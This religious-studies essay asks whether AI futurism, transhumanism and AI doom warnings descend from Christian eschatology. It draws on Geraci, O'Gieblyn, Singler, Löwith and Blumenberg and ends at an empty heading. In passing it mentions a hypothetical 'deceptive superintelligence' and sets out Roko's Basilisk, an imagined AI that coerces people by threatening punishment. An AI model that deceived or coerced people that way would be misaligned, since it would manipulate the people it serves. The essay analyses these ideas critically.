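# AI apocalypticism as secularized Christian eschatology: the religious-studies reading

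## What parallel did Robert Geraci find between AI futurism and Jewish and Christian apocalypse?

In the religious reading of artificial intelligence (AI), the hope that thinking machines will remake the world and the fear that they will end it are both Christian beliefs about the last days, with God removed. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed this reading at length in a 2010 book. Beth Singler has since studied the subject as an ethnographer, and the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn brought it to general readers with *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021).

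In the study of religion, eschatology is teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgement, resurrection and the world to come. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a decisive event that reveals its meaning and, usually, opens a better world. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that an "apocalypse" in the strict sense is only a text that recounts a divine unveiling. People now commonly use the word for any end of the world, including a nuclear or ecological one.

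The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Mind uploading is a proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer, where it would live on. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. AI doom is the prediction that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

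Someone who calls AI futurism Christianity in disguise may mean up to four different things:

- Resemblance: the two stories have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement.
- Descent: the AI story comes historically from the Christian one. This is an instance of the secularization thesis, the claim that a modern, non-religious idea is a religious one with God removed.
- Cultural specificity: the story is peculiar to the West, with its Christian past.
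- Bearing on truth: the religious shape of a prediction tells us something about whether to believe it.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Two peoples can tell similar flood stories without copying each other. Nuclear physicists eventually turned one metal into another, even though alchemists had wanted to do so for partly mystical reasons. Geraci's evidence is mostly about resemblance, so that is the claim to test first.

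### The pattern

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI. In the book of the same name two years later, he added a dualistic view of the world, which the believer's alienation makes worse and only the new world can end. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, quotes the full definition. Besides listing shared features, it makes a claim of descent, stating that this technological faith "directly borrows its sacred worldview" from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity.

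Geraci's ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and 4 Ezra, a Jewish work from around the end of the first century in which Ezra asks God why the wicked prosper while Zion lies in ruins. His modern sources are mainly Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist who had worked at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. Kurzweil, an inventor, followed with several books, of which *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the most detailed.

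Moravec argues that computing power grows exponentially, so machines will match human intelligence and then quickly pass it. Around the same time, he expects people to understand the brain well enough to copy a mind into a robot. People could make further copies, so an accident need not destroy the mind. Since he takes a person to be a pattern rather than a particular body, he thinks a sufficiently exact simulation of someone who has died would be that person again.

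Kurzweil agrees with most of this and adds a theory of history. According to his "law of accelerating returns", evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each advance provides better means of making the next. He divides cosmic history into six epochs and puts the singularity at the end of the fifth, in 2045 according to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward and turns the universe's "dumb" matter into something that thinks.

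| | Revelation, 4 Ezra, Paul | *Mind Children*, *The Singularity Is Near* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of suffering | Sin, death, Satan, and empires that oppress the faithful | The body: a slow brain, poor memory, early death |
| What drives history | God, who has measured out the times in advance | Evolution, carried on by technology |
| New world | A limited messianic reign, then a new creation | Superhuman machine intelligence, then a thinking cosmos |
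| New body | Paul's imperishable "spiritual body" | A machine body, or a mind running as software |
| Raising of the dead | God raises them; in Revelation and 4 Ezra, for judgement | Moravec: future minds simulate them. Kurzweil, in interviews: he will re-create his father |
| Inevitability | Revelation: these things "must soon take place" | Exponential trends that nothing has yet stopped |

The raising of the dead is the most striking parallel, because a forecaster who cared only about faster computers would have no reason to bring it up. Kurzweil means it literally. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he grants that a philosopher could deny that a re-creation of his dead father would be his father, but replies that the copy would resemble his father more closely than his father would if he were still alive.

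The parallels in the table's other rows are looser than they look. Ezra complains of injustice, because Rome has destroyed Jerusalem and God has apparently let it, while Moravec complains that people learn slowly and that their knowledge is lost when they die. Calling both complaints "alienation" leaves out the moral content of Ezra's. The two dualisms differ in a similar way. The ancient texts mainly divide good from evil and this age from the age to come, whereas Geraci and Robinson locate the AI version in the splits between mind and body and between software and hardware.

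The body also fits the parallel awkwardly. Paul expects a transformed body, and in the Catholic Catechism, which Cole-Turner quotes, the dead rise with the bodies "which they now bear." An uploaded mind has left its body behind. A robot chassis or a virtual avatar could be called a purified body, and Kurzweil writes that a virtual body will do in a virtual environment, but a Christian of Paul's time might well have thought uploading was the opposite of resurrection.

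Geraci and Robinson see a further parallel in the order of events. Revelation has a thousand-year reign on earth before the final new creation. (This passage gave millenarianism, the expectation of a coming age of perfection on earth, its name.) In Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999), machines first give humans a comfortable, Eden-like life and then sweep across the universe in a "Mind Fire." Geraci and Robinson say this shows "obvious influence." That seems too strong, since plenty of forecasts have two steps.

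### Who believes it?

The parallel would matter little if nobody took the futurists' books seriously, so Geraci also looked for readers and believers. He interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, which was about as favourable a site as he could have chosen. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) reports that many people there had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before he asked, though many of the older faculty had read *Mind Children* and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. He concedes that Western robotics research for the most part "does not and cannot depend" on such religious promises. But he also cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who complains that singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture,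 when believers are suddenly taken up into heaven, are in evangelical bookshops. Geraci's visit is better evidence than Lanier's impression as a critic, and it suggests that people there had heard of the idea but mostly did not talk about it.

The same article reports that 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but it gives no sample size. Geraci recruited respondents through robots.net and similar channels, so they were hobbyists who chose to answer. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that they agreed with the books, since plenty of people read Kurzweil in order to disagree with him.

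His fieldwork in Second Life, an online world that users build and explore as avatars, gave more direct evidence of what people believe. He joined in 2007 and spent several years there. Engadget reported that in his first survey of users, 20 percent said they would find Second Life an attractive alternative to earthly life if they could upload their minds into it. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) concludes that residents have adopted the AI apocalypse as a worldview that gives meaning to what they do there, and that many already wish to stay forever.

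A simpler explanation for the 20 percent may be that people were expressing fondness for a place they enjoy. Geraci's later article *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination* (2012) cites a survey by Edward Castronova in which 22 percent of players of EverQuest, an ordinary fantasy game, said they would live in its world if they could. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the match is only suggestive.

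That 2012 article also reports that 51 percent of transhumanists would find uploading into a game such as World of Warcraft appealing, a figure based on about 17 of 33 respondents. Geraci reached them through two transhumanist mailing lists, one of them run by the Order of Cosmic Engineers, whose stated purpose includes "enabling mind uploading." Even in this committed group, only about half liked the idea, though some of the rest may have wanted to be uploaded somewhere else.

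Committed transhumanists did at least recognise themselves in Geraci's account. In the blog post *Apocalyptic AI*, the transhumanist Prisco (2010) calls Geraci's book excellent, jokes about his "reconnaissance work behind transhumanist lines," and invites readers to hear him speak at Second Life's Singularity Club.

Outside these circles, Geraci points to the ideas' influence on government, which is easier to document. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored conferences on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and neuroscience. William Sims Bainbridge, who co-edited the proceedings, was a programme director at the foundation and a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of nanotechnology funding, and in 2007 its Joint Economic Committee published a report that cited him and discussed the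 singularity. Geraci also says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he gives no evidence to distinguish their influence from that of the ordinary industrial case for the money.

His other example is Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California with funding from Google and others. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. The curriculum ranged from biotechnology and energy to law and finance, so people may have applied without expecting to live forever. Geraci also cites a 2008 special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with over 385,000 readers, as proof of the movement's growing significance, although most of the contributors thought the singularity very distant or impossible. He is therefore counting attention to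 the movement, whether or not it was favourable. His examples establish that the ideas were circulating among engineers and officials by 2010. They are much weaker evidence of how many people believed the ideas, and almost no evidence of whether belief changed what anyone built.

### How selective is the pattern?

The differences are more informative than the parallels, and the largest is judgement. In Revelation and 4 Ezra, the dead rise to be judged, and the separation of the righteous from the wicked answers the complaint about injustice. Kurzweil's future has no such judgement, so a tyrant with a good enough brain scan would live as long as anyone else.

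Kurzweil's view also has no personal God who made the world and keeps his promises. Cole-Turner describes it as theistic only in the sense that "God" arrives at the end, as a product of the cosmic process. He also finds a difference in the human role by comparing Kurzweil with a more recent religious text than Geraci used, Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), a bestselling evangelical guide to the end times. Lindsey thinks technology only makes things worse and God does the rescuing, while Kurzweil thinks human technology starts the whole transformation and superhuman intelligence then takes over.

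Cole-Turner also finds a similarity that the three elements don't cover. Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the change within a generation, in distinct stages that they think can be known in advance. Lindsey expected it about forty years after the founding of Israel in 1948, and Kurzweil, writing in 2005, predicted it for 2045.

Geraci acknowledges that some writers fit the pattern poorly. Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. David Levy sympathises with Moravec and Kurzweil but does not say clearly whether humans will upload their minds. In the 2012 article Geraci adds Gregory Stock, who thinks people will prefer enhancing their bodies to leaving them, and notes that not all transhumanists want uploading. The full pattern therefore describes Moravec, Kurzweil and a small group around them, rather than AI research or even transhumanism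 as a whole.

The parallel also partly fits Marxism, which has nothing to do with AI. In Marxism, workers are alienated (Marx's own word), class struggle drives history, and the revolution is inevitable and leads in two stages to a classless society. These match four of the six rows, but nothing matches the new body or the raising of the dead. Marxism is an imperfect test of whether the parallel is too broad, though, because many writers have called it secularized eschatology too, and a defender of the religious reading could count the fit as a second success.

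A campaign to eradicate a disease is a better test of Geraci's pattern, and it matches only in outline. When the World Health Organization stepped up its fight against smallpox in 1967, it aimed to eliminate a source of suffering in about ten years and so make a better world. But nobody thought success was inevitable, and the better world would be the present one without smallpox, with no resurrection of the dead.

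How selective the parallel is depends on how much detail it includes. If it includes uploading and resurrection, it is selective and fits Moravec and Kurzweil well. Geraci gives a broader version in AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, where both sides simply expect an imminent and perfect new world that solves the problems of this one. That version also easily fits Marxism and many other political utopias. In the same interview, Geraci admits that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere, like a worker whose only tool is a hammer, though he doubts he is far wrong here.

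Recent writers have mostly taken up the looser version and applied it to AI companies. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts from Geraci's 2008 article and sets out six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a supernatural intervention and a utopia. Thelot finds these stages in the race for artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promise will benefit everyone. In this reading, mass unemployment is the tribulation, a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist, and the researcher who works out how to give it human values is the saviour. Thelot also adds the missing judgement, arguing that only those who can afford the technology will be saved. This is a fair worry about inequality, but it is Thelot's own. No AI company presents excluding the poor as justice, whereas separating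 the saved from the damned is the point of the story in Revelation.

Thelot also assembles the six stages from people who disagree with one another. The prophecy of escape from the body comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat to survival comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who want to stop the optimists from building the technology. A story combining both camps will fit a template more easily than any one person's beliefs. The template is also broad. Thelot's own example of a secular "intervention" is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

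## Do ideas about the singularity descend from Christian ones, or only resemble them?

Showing that ideas about the singularity descend from Christian ones requires specific people and dates. Meghan O'Gieblyn provides both, though she starts with her own life. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) recalls studying at a Bible school whose theology divided history into stages of God's revelation and put the present in the second-to-last. She lost her faith, largely because she could not see why a good God would allow so much suffering. In 2006 she read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), whose epochs, like the stages she had been taught, led up to an imminent transformation. She became obsessed with the book, and at the worst point she searched her old study Bible for signs of the coming machines.

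In The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), she says she was slow to notice the likeness because the transhumanists she read were all vehement atheists. She is blunter in passages from her 2021 book quoted in The Marginalian's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2023), where she calls transhumanism "an outgrowth of Christian eschatology." She also calls her interest in Kurzweil "a kind of transference", the psychoanalytic term for moving old feelings onto a new object.

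This is good evidence of why Kurzweil's book appealed to someone who had lost a religion, but poor evidence of where the book came from, since a reader's reasons for loving a book may differ from the author's reasons for writing it. Bible school had also trained O'Gieblyn to see history as a series of stages, but such schemes are not especially Christian. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French revolutionary and critic of the church, divided history into ten epochs in a work published in 1795, with the future as the last.

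### From Roger Bacon to Kurzweil

O'Gieblyn's historical argument does not depend on her biography. She says that since the Middle Ages a minority of Christians have believed that people could bring about the resurrection themselves, through science, and that modern transhumanists took over this project and dropped God from it.

O'Gieblyn begins with Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who, she says, tried to make an elixir that would mimic the resurrection Paul describes. If so, his motive was Christian, but people wanted to escape death long before Christianity. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher and transhumanist Nick Bostrom, starts much earlier, citing the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who fetches a herb of immortality from the sea floor, and the Taoists who sought physical immortality in China. O'Gieblyn also doesn't name anyone who passed Bacon's project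 on to the next experimenter in her account, six centuries later.

The word "transhuman" has a clearer Christian source. Dante invented the Italian verb *trasumanar* for what happens to him as he rises into heaven, and Henry Francis Cary's 1814 translation has "transhuman change." The line comes in the first canto of the *Paradiso* and describes a man who is still alive, so O'Gieblyn isn't quite right to say that Dante is dramatising the resurrection. Dante turns to the resurrection in canto fourteen. In the lines that First Things' *Lifted to Glory* quotes, the blessed are still waiting for the day when "the flesh is once again our dress."

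The next figure in the line is Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov thought people could take charge of evolution and use it to raise the dead, "a task not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour." His idea is the closest in the line to Kurzweil's plan to re-create his father, and Fedorov meant it as Christianity. O'Gieblyn then writes that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, carried the theory into the twentieth century. The only connection she gives is that Teilhard believed something similar.

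Teilhard expected a global network of machines to join human minds together until humanity reached an "Omega Point" and merged with God. O'Gieblyn calls this an "intelligence explosion" and an obvious precursor of the singularity. But the statistician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for a different process, in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, leaving human minds behind. Using Good's phrase for Teilhard's merging of minds makes the two ideas look more alike than they are.

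The link from Teilhard to the biologist Julian Huxley is the best documented in the line. They were friends, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English edition of Teilhard's main work. O'Gieblyn thinks Huxley took the word "transhumanism" from Teilhard and stripped it of its theology. The dates are consistent with that, but also with other origins for the word. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (Dard and Moatti, 2016) traced most of the uses below.

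| Date | Writer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Early 14th century | Dante | *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human |
| 1814 | Cary | "transhuman," translating Dante |
| 1939 | Jean Coutrot, a French engineer | *transhumanisme*, partly for a humanity that science will help to transform |
| 1940 | W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian essayist | "transhumanism" in Saint Paul |
| 1949 | Teilhard | *se trans-humaniser*, to transhumanise oneself |
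| 1951 | Huxley | "transhumanism," in a lecture |
| 1957 | Huxley | "transhumanism," in print |

O'Gieblyn dates Huxley's use of the word to 1951 in her essay and to 1957 in the interview, and the table shows how both dates arose. Some sources mistakenly give 1927. Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* that year, but the word appears only in the revised edition of 1957, which reprints the lecture.

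Huxley could have found the word "transhumanism" in Lighthall, who apparently took it from Dante, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *WD Lighthall*. Or he could have heard it from his brother Aldous, who was a friend of Coutrot's. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle whether it passed from Coutrot to the Huxleys or the other way. Coutrot's use was secular, which seems to count against O'Gieblyn's account, but he also admired Teilhard. At a public reading of one of Teilhard's texts in 1938, he said he was deeply struck by its parallels with his own work. So the religious and secular versions were in contact from the start, and neither clearly came first. Huxley was already arguing for a religion without God in 1927, and did not need Teilhard for that idea.

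The evidence for descent is thin after Huxley, although O'Gieblyn calls this part of the history "a pretty clear lineage." The modern movement began in California in the late 1980s with a group who called themselves Extropians. A decade later, Quinn (1998) asked on the group's mailing list, in a post titled *The first transhumanist*, whether anyone there was familiar with Huxley's writing. The question suggests that the group didn't generally regard Huxley as a founder, though it doesn't prove that the other members were ignorant of him.

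The Extropians' circle knew about Dante. In *Transhuman and Transhumanism*, Vita-More draws on a report she wrote in 1989 and traces the word "transhuman" to the *Divine Comedy* and then to T. S. Eliot. O'Gieblyn complains that the movement leaves out its religious background, but Vita-More, a prominent transhumanist, is a counterexample, at least on the word's origin.

O'Gieblyn ends the lineage she traces with Kurzweil, who she says brought the Extropians' ideas to a wide public. He did make such ideas famous, but Moravec had already published the case for mind uploading in 1988, so Kurzweil didn't need the Extropians to learn of it.

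The clearest borrowing from Teilhard is by the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that computation at the end of the universe will bring everyone back to life. Edwards (2025), in *The Fathers, Computers and Us*, notes that Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard and cited a study of the early Christian theologian Origen. Bostrom treats Teilhard's and Tipler's ideas as a separate "eschatological version" of the singularity idea, and says it has not caught on among transhumanists.

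### The person as a pattern

O'Gieblyn's best single parallel also involves Origen, who taught in Alexandria in the third century. Christians of the time had to explain how God could raise a body that had rotted or that animals had eaten. Origen's treatise on the resurrection is lost, but an opponent preserved the argument. Methodius, in *From the Discourse on the Resurrection*, reports it roughly as follows:

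1. The matter of a living body is always wearing out and being replaced.
2. What stays the same is the form, the appearance by which we recognise someone.
3. So the resurrection will restore the form, stamped on a new spiritual body, and the old flesh will not return.

Kurzweil's argument for uploading is nearly the same. He calls himself a "patternist" and takes a person to be "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time." He compares this pattern to the ripples in a river, which keep their shape while the water changes. If only the pattern matters, a person could survive as a computer that continues their pattern.

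Even the objections to the two sets of ideas match. In the longer extract, CCEL's *A Synopsis of Some Apostolic Words from the Same Discourse*, Methodius compares the body to a bronze statue. If the statue is melted, the bronze survives but the shape does not, because a shape cannot exist apart from its material. If God then makes something that looks the same in a finer material, Methodius says, it only resembles the original. Critics of uploading make the same objection about a copied mind.

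O'Gieblyn grants that the transhumanists were obviously not reading the Church Fathers, and asks why the same metaphors keep coming back. She suggests that an ideology that grew out of Christian eschatology would inherit its problems. A simpler answer is that anyone who notices that bodies replace their matter, but still wants the same person to survive, will probably identify the person with a form or pattern and then have to face the objection about copies.

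Kurzweil also had much nearer sources. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1950 that "we are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." The same book compares people to whirlpools in a river and discusses sending a person by telegraph. Moravec's "pattern and the process", as Lorrimar quotes it, is another nearer source. Lorrimar traces the computational view of the brain behind such claims to John von Neumann in the 1950s.

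The two arguments also explain different things. In Origen, as Edwards explains, the form of the body passes to the soul and gives it a vehicle. The soul already makes the risen person the same person, so Origen needs the form only to explain in what sense the body is the same. Kurzweil's account has no soul, so the pattern has to be the whole person. Heide, in *Heresy, Hermeneutics, and the Hellenization of Christianity*, adds that Origen repeatedly insisted that soul and body are inseparable, which is hard to reconcile with a mind that moves between machines.

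O'Gieblyn also says that transhumanists argue about bodily resurrection as though nobody had done so before. Her example is the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who insists that uploading would intensify the flesh rather than leave it behind. Steinhart is an odd example, since he had published an article on Teilhard and transhumanism in 2008.

### The Enlightenment ancestry

In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom instead says the movement has roots in "rational humanism", which relies on observation and reason rather than revelation. In 1486 Pico della Mirandola wrote that human beings have no fixed form and must shape themselves. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 to master nature through experiment. Condorcet thought medicine might lengthen life without any assignable limit, though he added that people would not become immortal. Benjamin Franklin wished that someone could preserve him in a cask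 of Madeira and wake him a century later.

On the singularity, Bostrom first cites a conversation with von Neumann, reported in 1958, about technological progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. He then cites Good's 1965 argument and a 1993 paper in which Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. All three were reasoning about technology, and none of the passages Bostrom quotes depends on a religious premise.

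Bostrom isn't neutral about where transhumanism came from. The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon observes that transhumanists use their Enlightenment inheritance to make their views respectable. That inheritance is also less secular than Bostrom makes it sound. In the passage he quotes from Pico, God is speaking to Adam. Francis Bacon ended the book Bostrom cites by saying that the arts and sciences could partly restore the dominion over nature that humanity lost in the Fall. The transhumanist James Hughes points out that Kant argued for inevitable progress on religious grounds. Transhumanism's Enlightenment origins therefore don't rule out earlier Christian ones.

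### Löwith and Blumenberg on secularization

The philosopher Karl Löwith made that argument about the whole modern belief in progress. *Meaning in History* (1949) works backwards from Marx and Hegel, through Condorcet and Voltaire, to Augustine and the Bible. Löwith says that Greek historians mostly saw events as moving in cycles, while the biblical writers looked forward to a final goal that would give meaning to everything before it. In his account, modern believers in progress kept this Christian hope but replaced providence with human effort. If Löwith is right, Condorcet belongs in O'Gieblyn's line as well as in Bostrom's.

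Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularization" had once been a legal term for the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought that historians who borrowed it should meet a similar standard of proof. They should show that the idea originally belonged to Christianity and that the modern idea is the same one. He thought the idea of progress failed this test. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas progress continues a process already under way. The idea of progress also had separate origins, for instance in astronomy, where some measurements take longer than a lifetime, so each generation has to build on the last one's records. And for centuries Christians had feared the end more than they hoped for it, and had even prayed for its delay, so there was less hope to take over than Löwith supposed.

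Blumenberg did allow for a connection. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for. When people lost faith in the Christian answer, the question remained, and thinkers stretched a modest idea about the growth of knowledge until it seemed to answer that question. He called this replacement of an old answer by a new one "reoccupation". Löwith replied in a 1968 review that he had meant only that biblical faith gave people an outlook on the future that made belief in progress possible. This is a much weaker claim than saying that belief in progress inherited Christian hope, and it is easier to defend.

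Blumenberg's contrast between change from outside history and change from within it doesn't fit every Christian, either. Fedorov expected human labour to raise the dead, and postmillennialist Christians hoped to build a better world before Christ's return.

Kurzweil doesn't fit neatly into either philosopher's account. According to the Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage while also predicting a radical break with human history. Kurzweil does both. His law of accelerating returns is progress in Blumenberg's sense. He plots, for example, the computing power that a dollar buys and extends the fitted curve into the future. Unlike predictions of the Second Coming, his forecasts extrapolate from measured growth, and anyone can check them against the next few years of data.

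The singularity doesn't follow from the curve alone. If computing power doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/*d*) times what it was. This is finite at every date. The curve also rises by the same factor in any two periods of equal length, so no point on it is special. O'Gieblyn's image of progress turning "into a vertical line" in 2045 would need a different kind of growth. For example, if a quantity *x* grows at a rate *kx*², then *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at time *T*. Kurzweil's curves never become infinite, even where the exponential rate itself increases. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. At a steady rate of doubling, a threshold of a million instead of a billion would put the date about ten doublings earlier.

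Good's argument offers a better reason to expect a break, because machines that design their own successors might cause a sudden change. People would struggle to foresee what came next, since the machines would be much cleverer than they are. The cause would still lie inside history, so by Blumenberg's test the argument is a forecast, though a drastic one.

Kurzweil also describes a sixth epoch, in which the universe wakes up, but no trend in computing implies that cosmic history has been heading towards intelligence all along, or that this awakening would complete it. Löwith would say that Kurzweil has kept the Christian goal. Blumenberg would say that he has stretched a theory about technology to answer a question Christianity left behind. Blumenberg's seems the better description, because the contacts in the line of descent O'Gieblyn traces are too patchy to show that Kurzweil inherited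 the answer itself. She comes close to Blumenberg's view in her 2021 book when she writes, "All the eternal questions have become engineering problems." That statement needs much less evidence than her claim that transhumanism is an outgrowth of Christian eschatology.

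## Do warnings of AI doom follow the same religious pattern, and would that count against them?

Kurzweil and Moravec look forward to superhuman AI, but many people dread it. Beth Singler compared the two attitudes in ethnographic work that she published in 2019. To study the hopeful side, she joined in the discussions at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. About 60 people attended, mostly young men studying philosophy or science. To study the fearful side, she chose LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for "refining the art of human rationality," where she mostly read without posting.

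Singler calls the first attitude existential hope. One speaker, whom she calls E, told the conference that there was a strong moral duty to end unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, and that technology could do it by redesigning minds and bodies. Existential despair is the expectation that machines will leave people inferior, dominated and miserable. Singler thinks anxiety underlies both, because the hopeful are also unhappy with the world as it is.

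Singler explains the fear by describing AI as "mind out of place." The anthropologist Mary Douglas had described dirt as matter out of place, since soil belongs in a garden but not on a carpet. Singler suggests that people similarly become anxious when they sense a mind where they don't expect one. This may well explain why people on Twitter reacted to a video of a leaping robot with comments like "Kill it now." It explains less about Yudkowsky's fears, because his claim is about what a very capable machine would do, and that claim would be just as worrying if the machine seemed ordinary.

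Singler also points out that prophecy is a call to action as well as a prediction. E told the academics in the audience that they should "not just be writing articles in journals." Some LessWrong members belong to effective altruism, a movement whose followers often pledge a tenth of their income to the charities they think do the most good, and Singler compares the pledge to a tithe. The comparison is fair, but a call to action doesn't make a warning religious, since flood warnings also tell people to act. When she suggested to a group at the conference that their search for the ultimate good sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. They could have been wrong about themselves, but her evidence for that was mainly that the two sounded alike.

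### Roko's Basilisk

Singler's main example of despair began in July 2010, when a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build. This AI would work out what humanity would want on reflection and then bring it about. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the community's own reference page, the argument ran roughly like this:

1. An AI that cared about humanity would want to exist as soon as possible.
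2. It would arrive sooner if the people who knew about the dangers of AI gave all their spare money to the cause.
3. The AI can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who knew and held back, some of them will give more.
4. So it has a reason to be the kind of AI that carries out the punishment, especially against people who had thought of this argument, since they were best placed to predict it.

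The third step relies on a decision theory that Yudkowsky had proposed. An agent following standard theory considers only what its action will cause, while one following Yudkowsky's also takes account of other agents who can predict the action accurately. This explains, for instance, why two copies of the same program should cooperate. A basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and the argument got the name because reading it was supposed to put you in danger.

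Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers." The ban lasted more than five years and made the argument famous. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right, but was angry that someone who believed he had found a dangerous idea would promptly publish it.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler (2017) connects Roko's Basilisk with older religious arguments and calls the expectations behind it "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a setting most people consider secular. Her title refers to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Suppose God exists with probability *p* and unbelievers suffer an infinite loss if he does. The expected loss from unbelief is then *p* × ∞, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, so it outweighs any finite loss from believing.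 Singler notes in her blog post *Don't Read This Post* (2016) that some forum members had themselves dismissed the Basilisk as a reworking of Pascal. In her 2019 study, she adds that others said they had already met it in Sunday school.

Unlike Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on how people bet, the Basilisk will exist only if somebody builds it. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with those values. Singler, like many journalists, retells the argument as a reason to help create the AI, which makes it sound more like a demand for worship than it was.

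Most members thought the argument failed anyway. Once the AI exists, torturing people would use up resources and change nothing. Even under Yudkowsky's decision theory, the threat works only on someone who can model the machine well enough to know that it would follow through, and he said nobody on Earth could do that. The AI would do better to let people fear the punishment and then not carry it out.

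In the community's 2016 survey, 5 percent of the 1,469 people who answered the question thought Roko's argument was correct, 23 percent accepted it but thought its conclusions failed for other reasons, and 72 percent rejected it. Just over half had worried about the Basilisk at some time, but 88 percent of those had worried for an hour or less. Thirteen people had worried for a month or more. These figures show that the Basilisk was not a shared belief, but they don't show that the harm was trivial, because anyone who left the forum in distress may be missing from them.

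Critics also suspected that fear of the Basilisk brought in donations for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Singler mentions that this could be compared to medieval indulgences. People who thought the Basilisk argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, but their gifts made up only about 5 percent of the total, roughly in proportion to their numbers.

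### Where the fearful come from

The same survey gives some idea of whether members could have carried the pattern over from a religious childhood. Of its respondents, 84.2 percent held no religious views, but only 29.9 percent came from families without religion. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54 percent had a religious family and were not religious themselves. The forum's *2014 Survey Results* list 38.6 percent of family backgrounds as Protestant, 25.1 percent as Catholic and 9.4 percent as Jewish. However, more respondents described their families as lukewarm believers than as committed ones.

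Many members could therefore have moved from a lost faith to a new one, as O'Gieblyn did, but the figures can't show that they did. More than half of the 2016 respondents lived in the United States, where religious families are common, so a survey of an unrelated group there, such as a chess club, might have produced similar numbers. It would be better to test whether members from religious families fear AI more than other members do, but Singler doesn't make that comparison.

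Her later work covers people whose interest in AI is openly religious. *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Singler, 2025) sorts religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation. A review by Lemasters (2024), *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, highlights her discussion of two new religious movements, Theta Noir and the Turing Church. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who praised Geraci's book, founded the Turing Church. These groups show that AI can become an object of faith, but they mostly welcome superintelligence, so they are weak evidence about the people who fear it.

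Singler has also studied tweets in which people call themselves "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a platform brings their work a large audience. She takes the phrase as a sign that people think of AI in godlike terms, though many of them may mean nothing religious by it, like people who say "bless you" after a sneeze.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, make the broader claim that AI is a millenarian project. Their reasons are that human-level AI always seems to lie in the future, and that people under stress look to it for rescue from outside, as earlier groups looked to the Second Coming. The first reason is weak, since powered flight also lay in the future for centuries, until 1903. The second might explain why a hopeful public listens to AI companies, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he thinks AI will kill us.

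### Two Christian endings and a modern one

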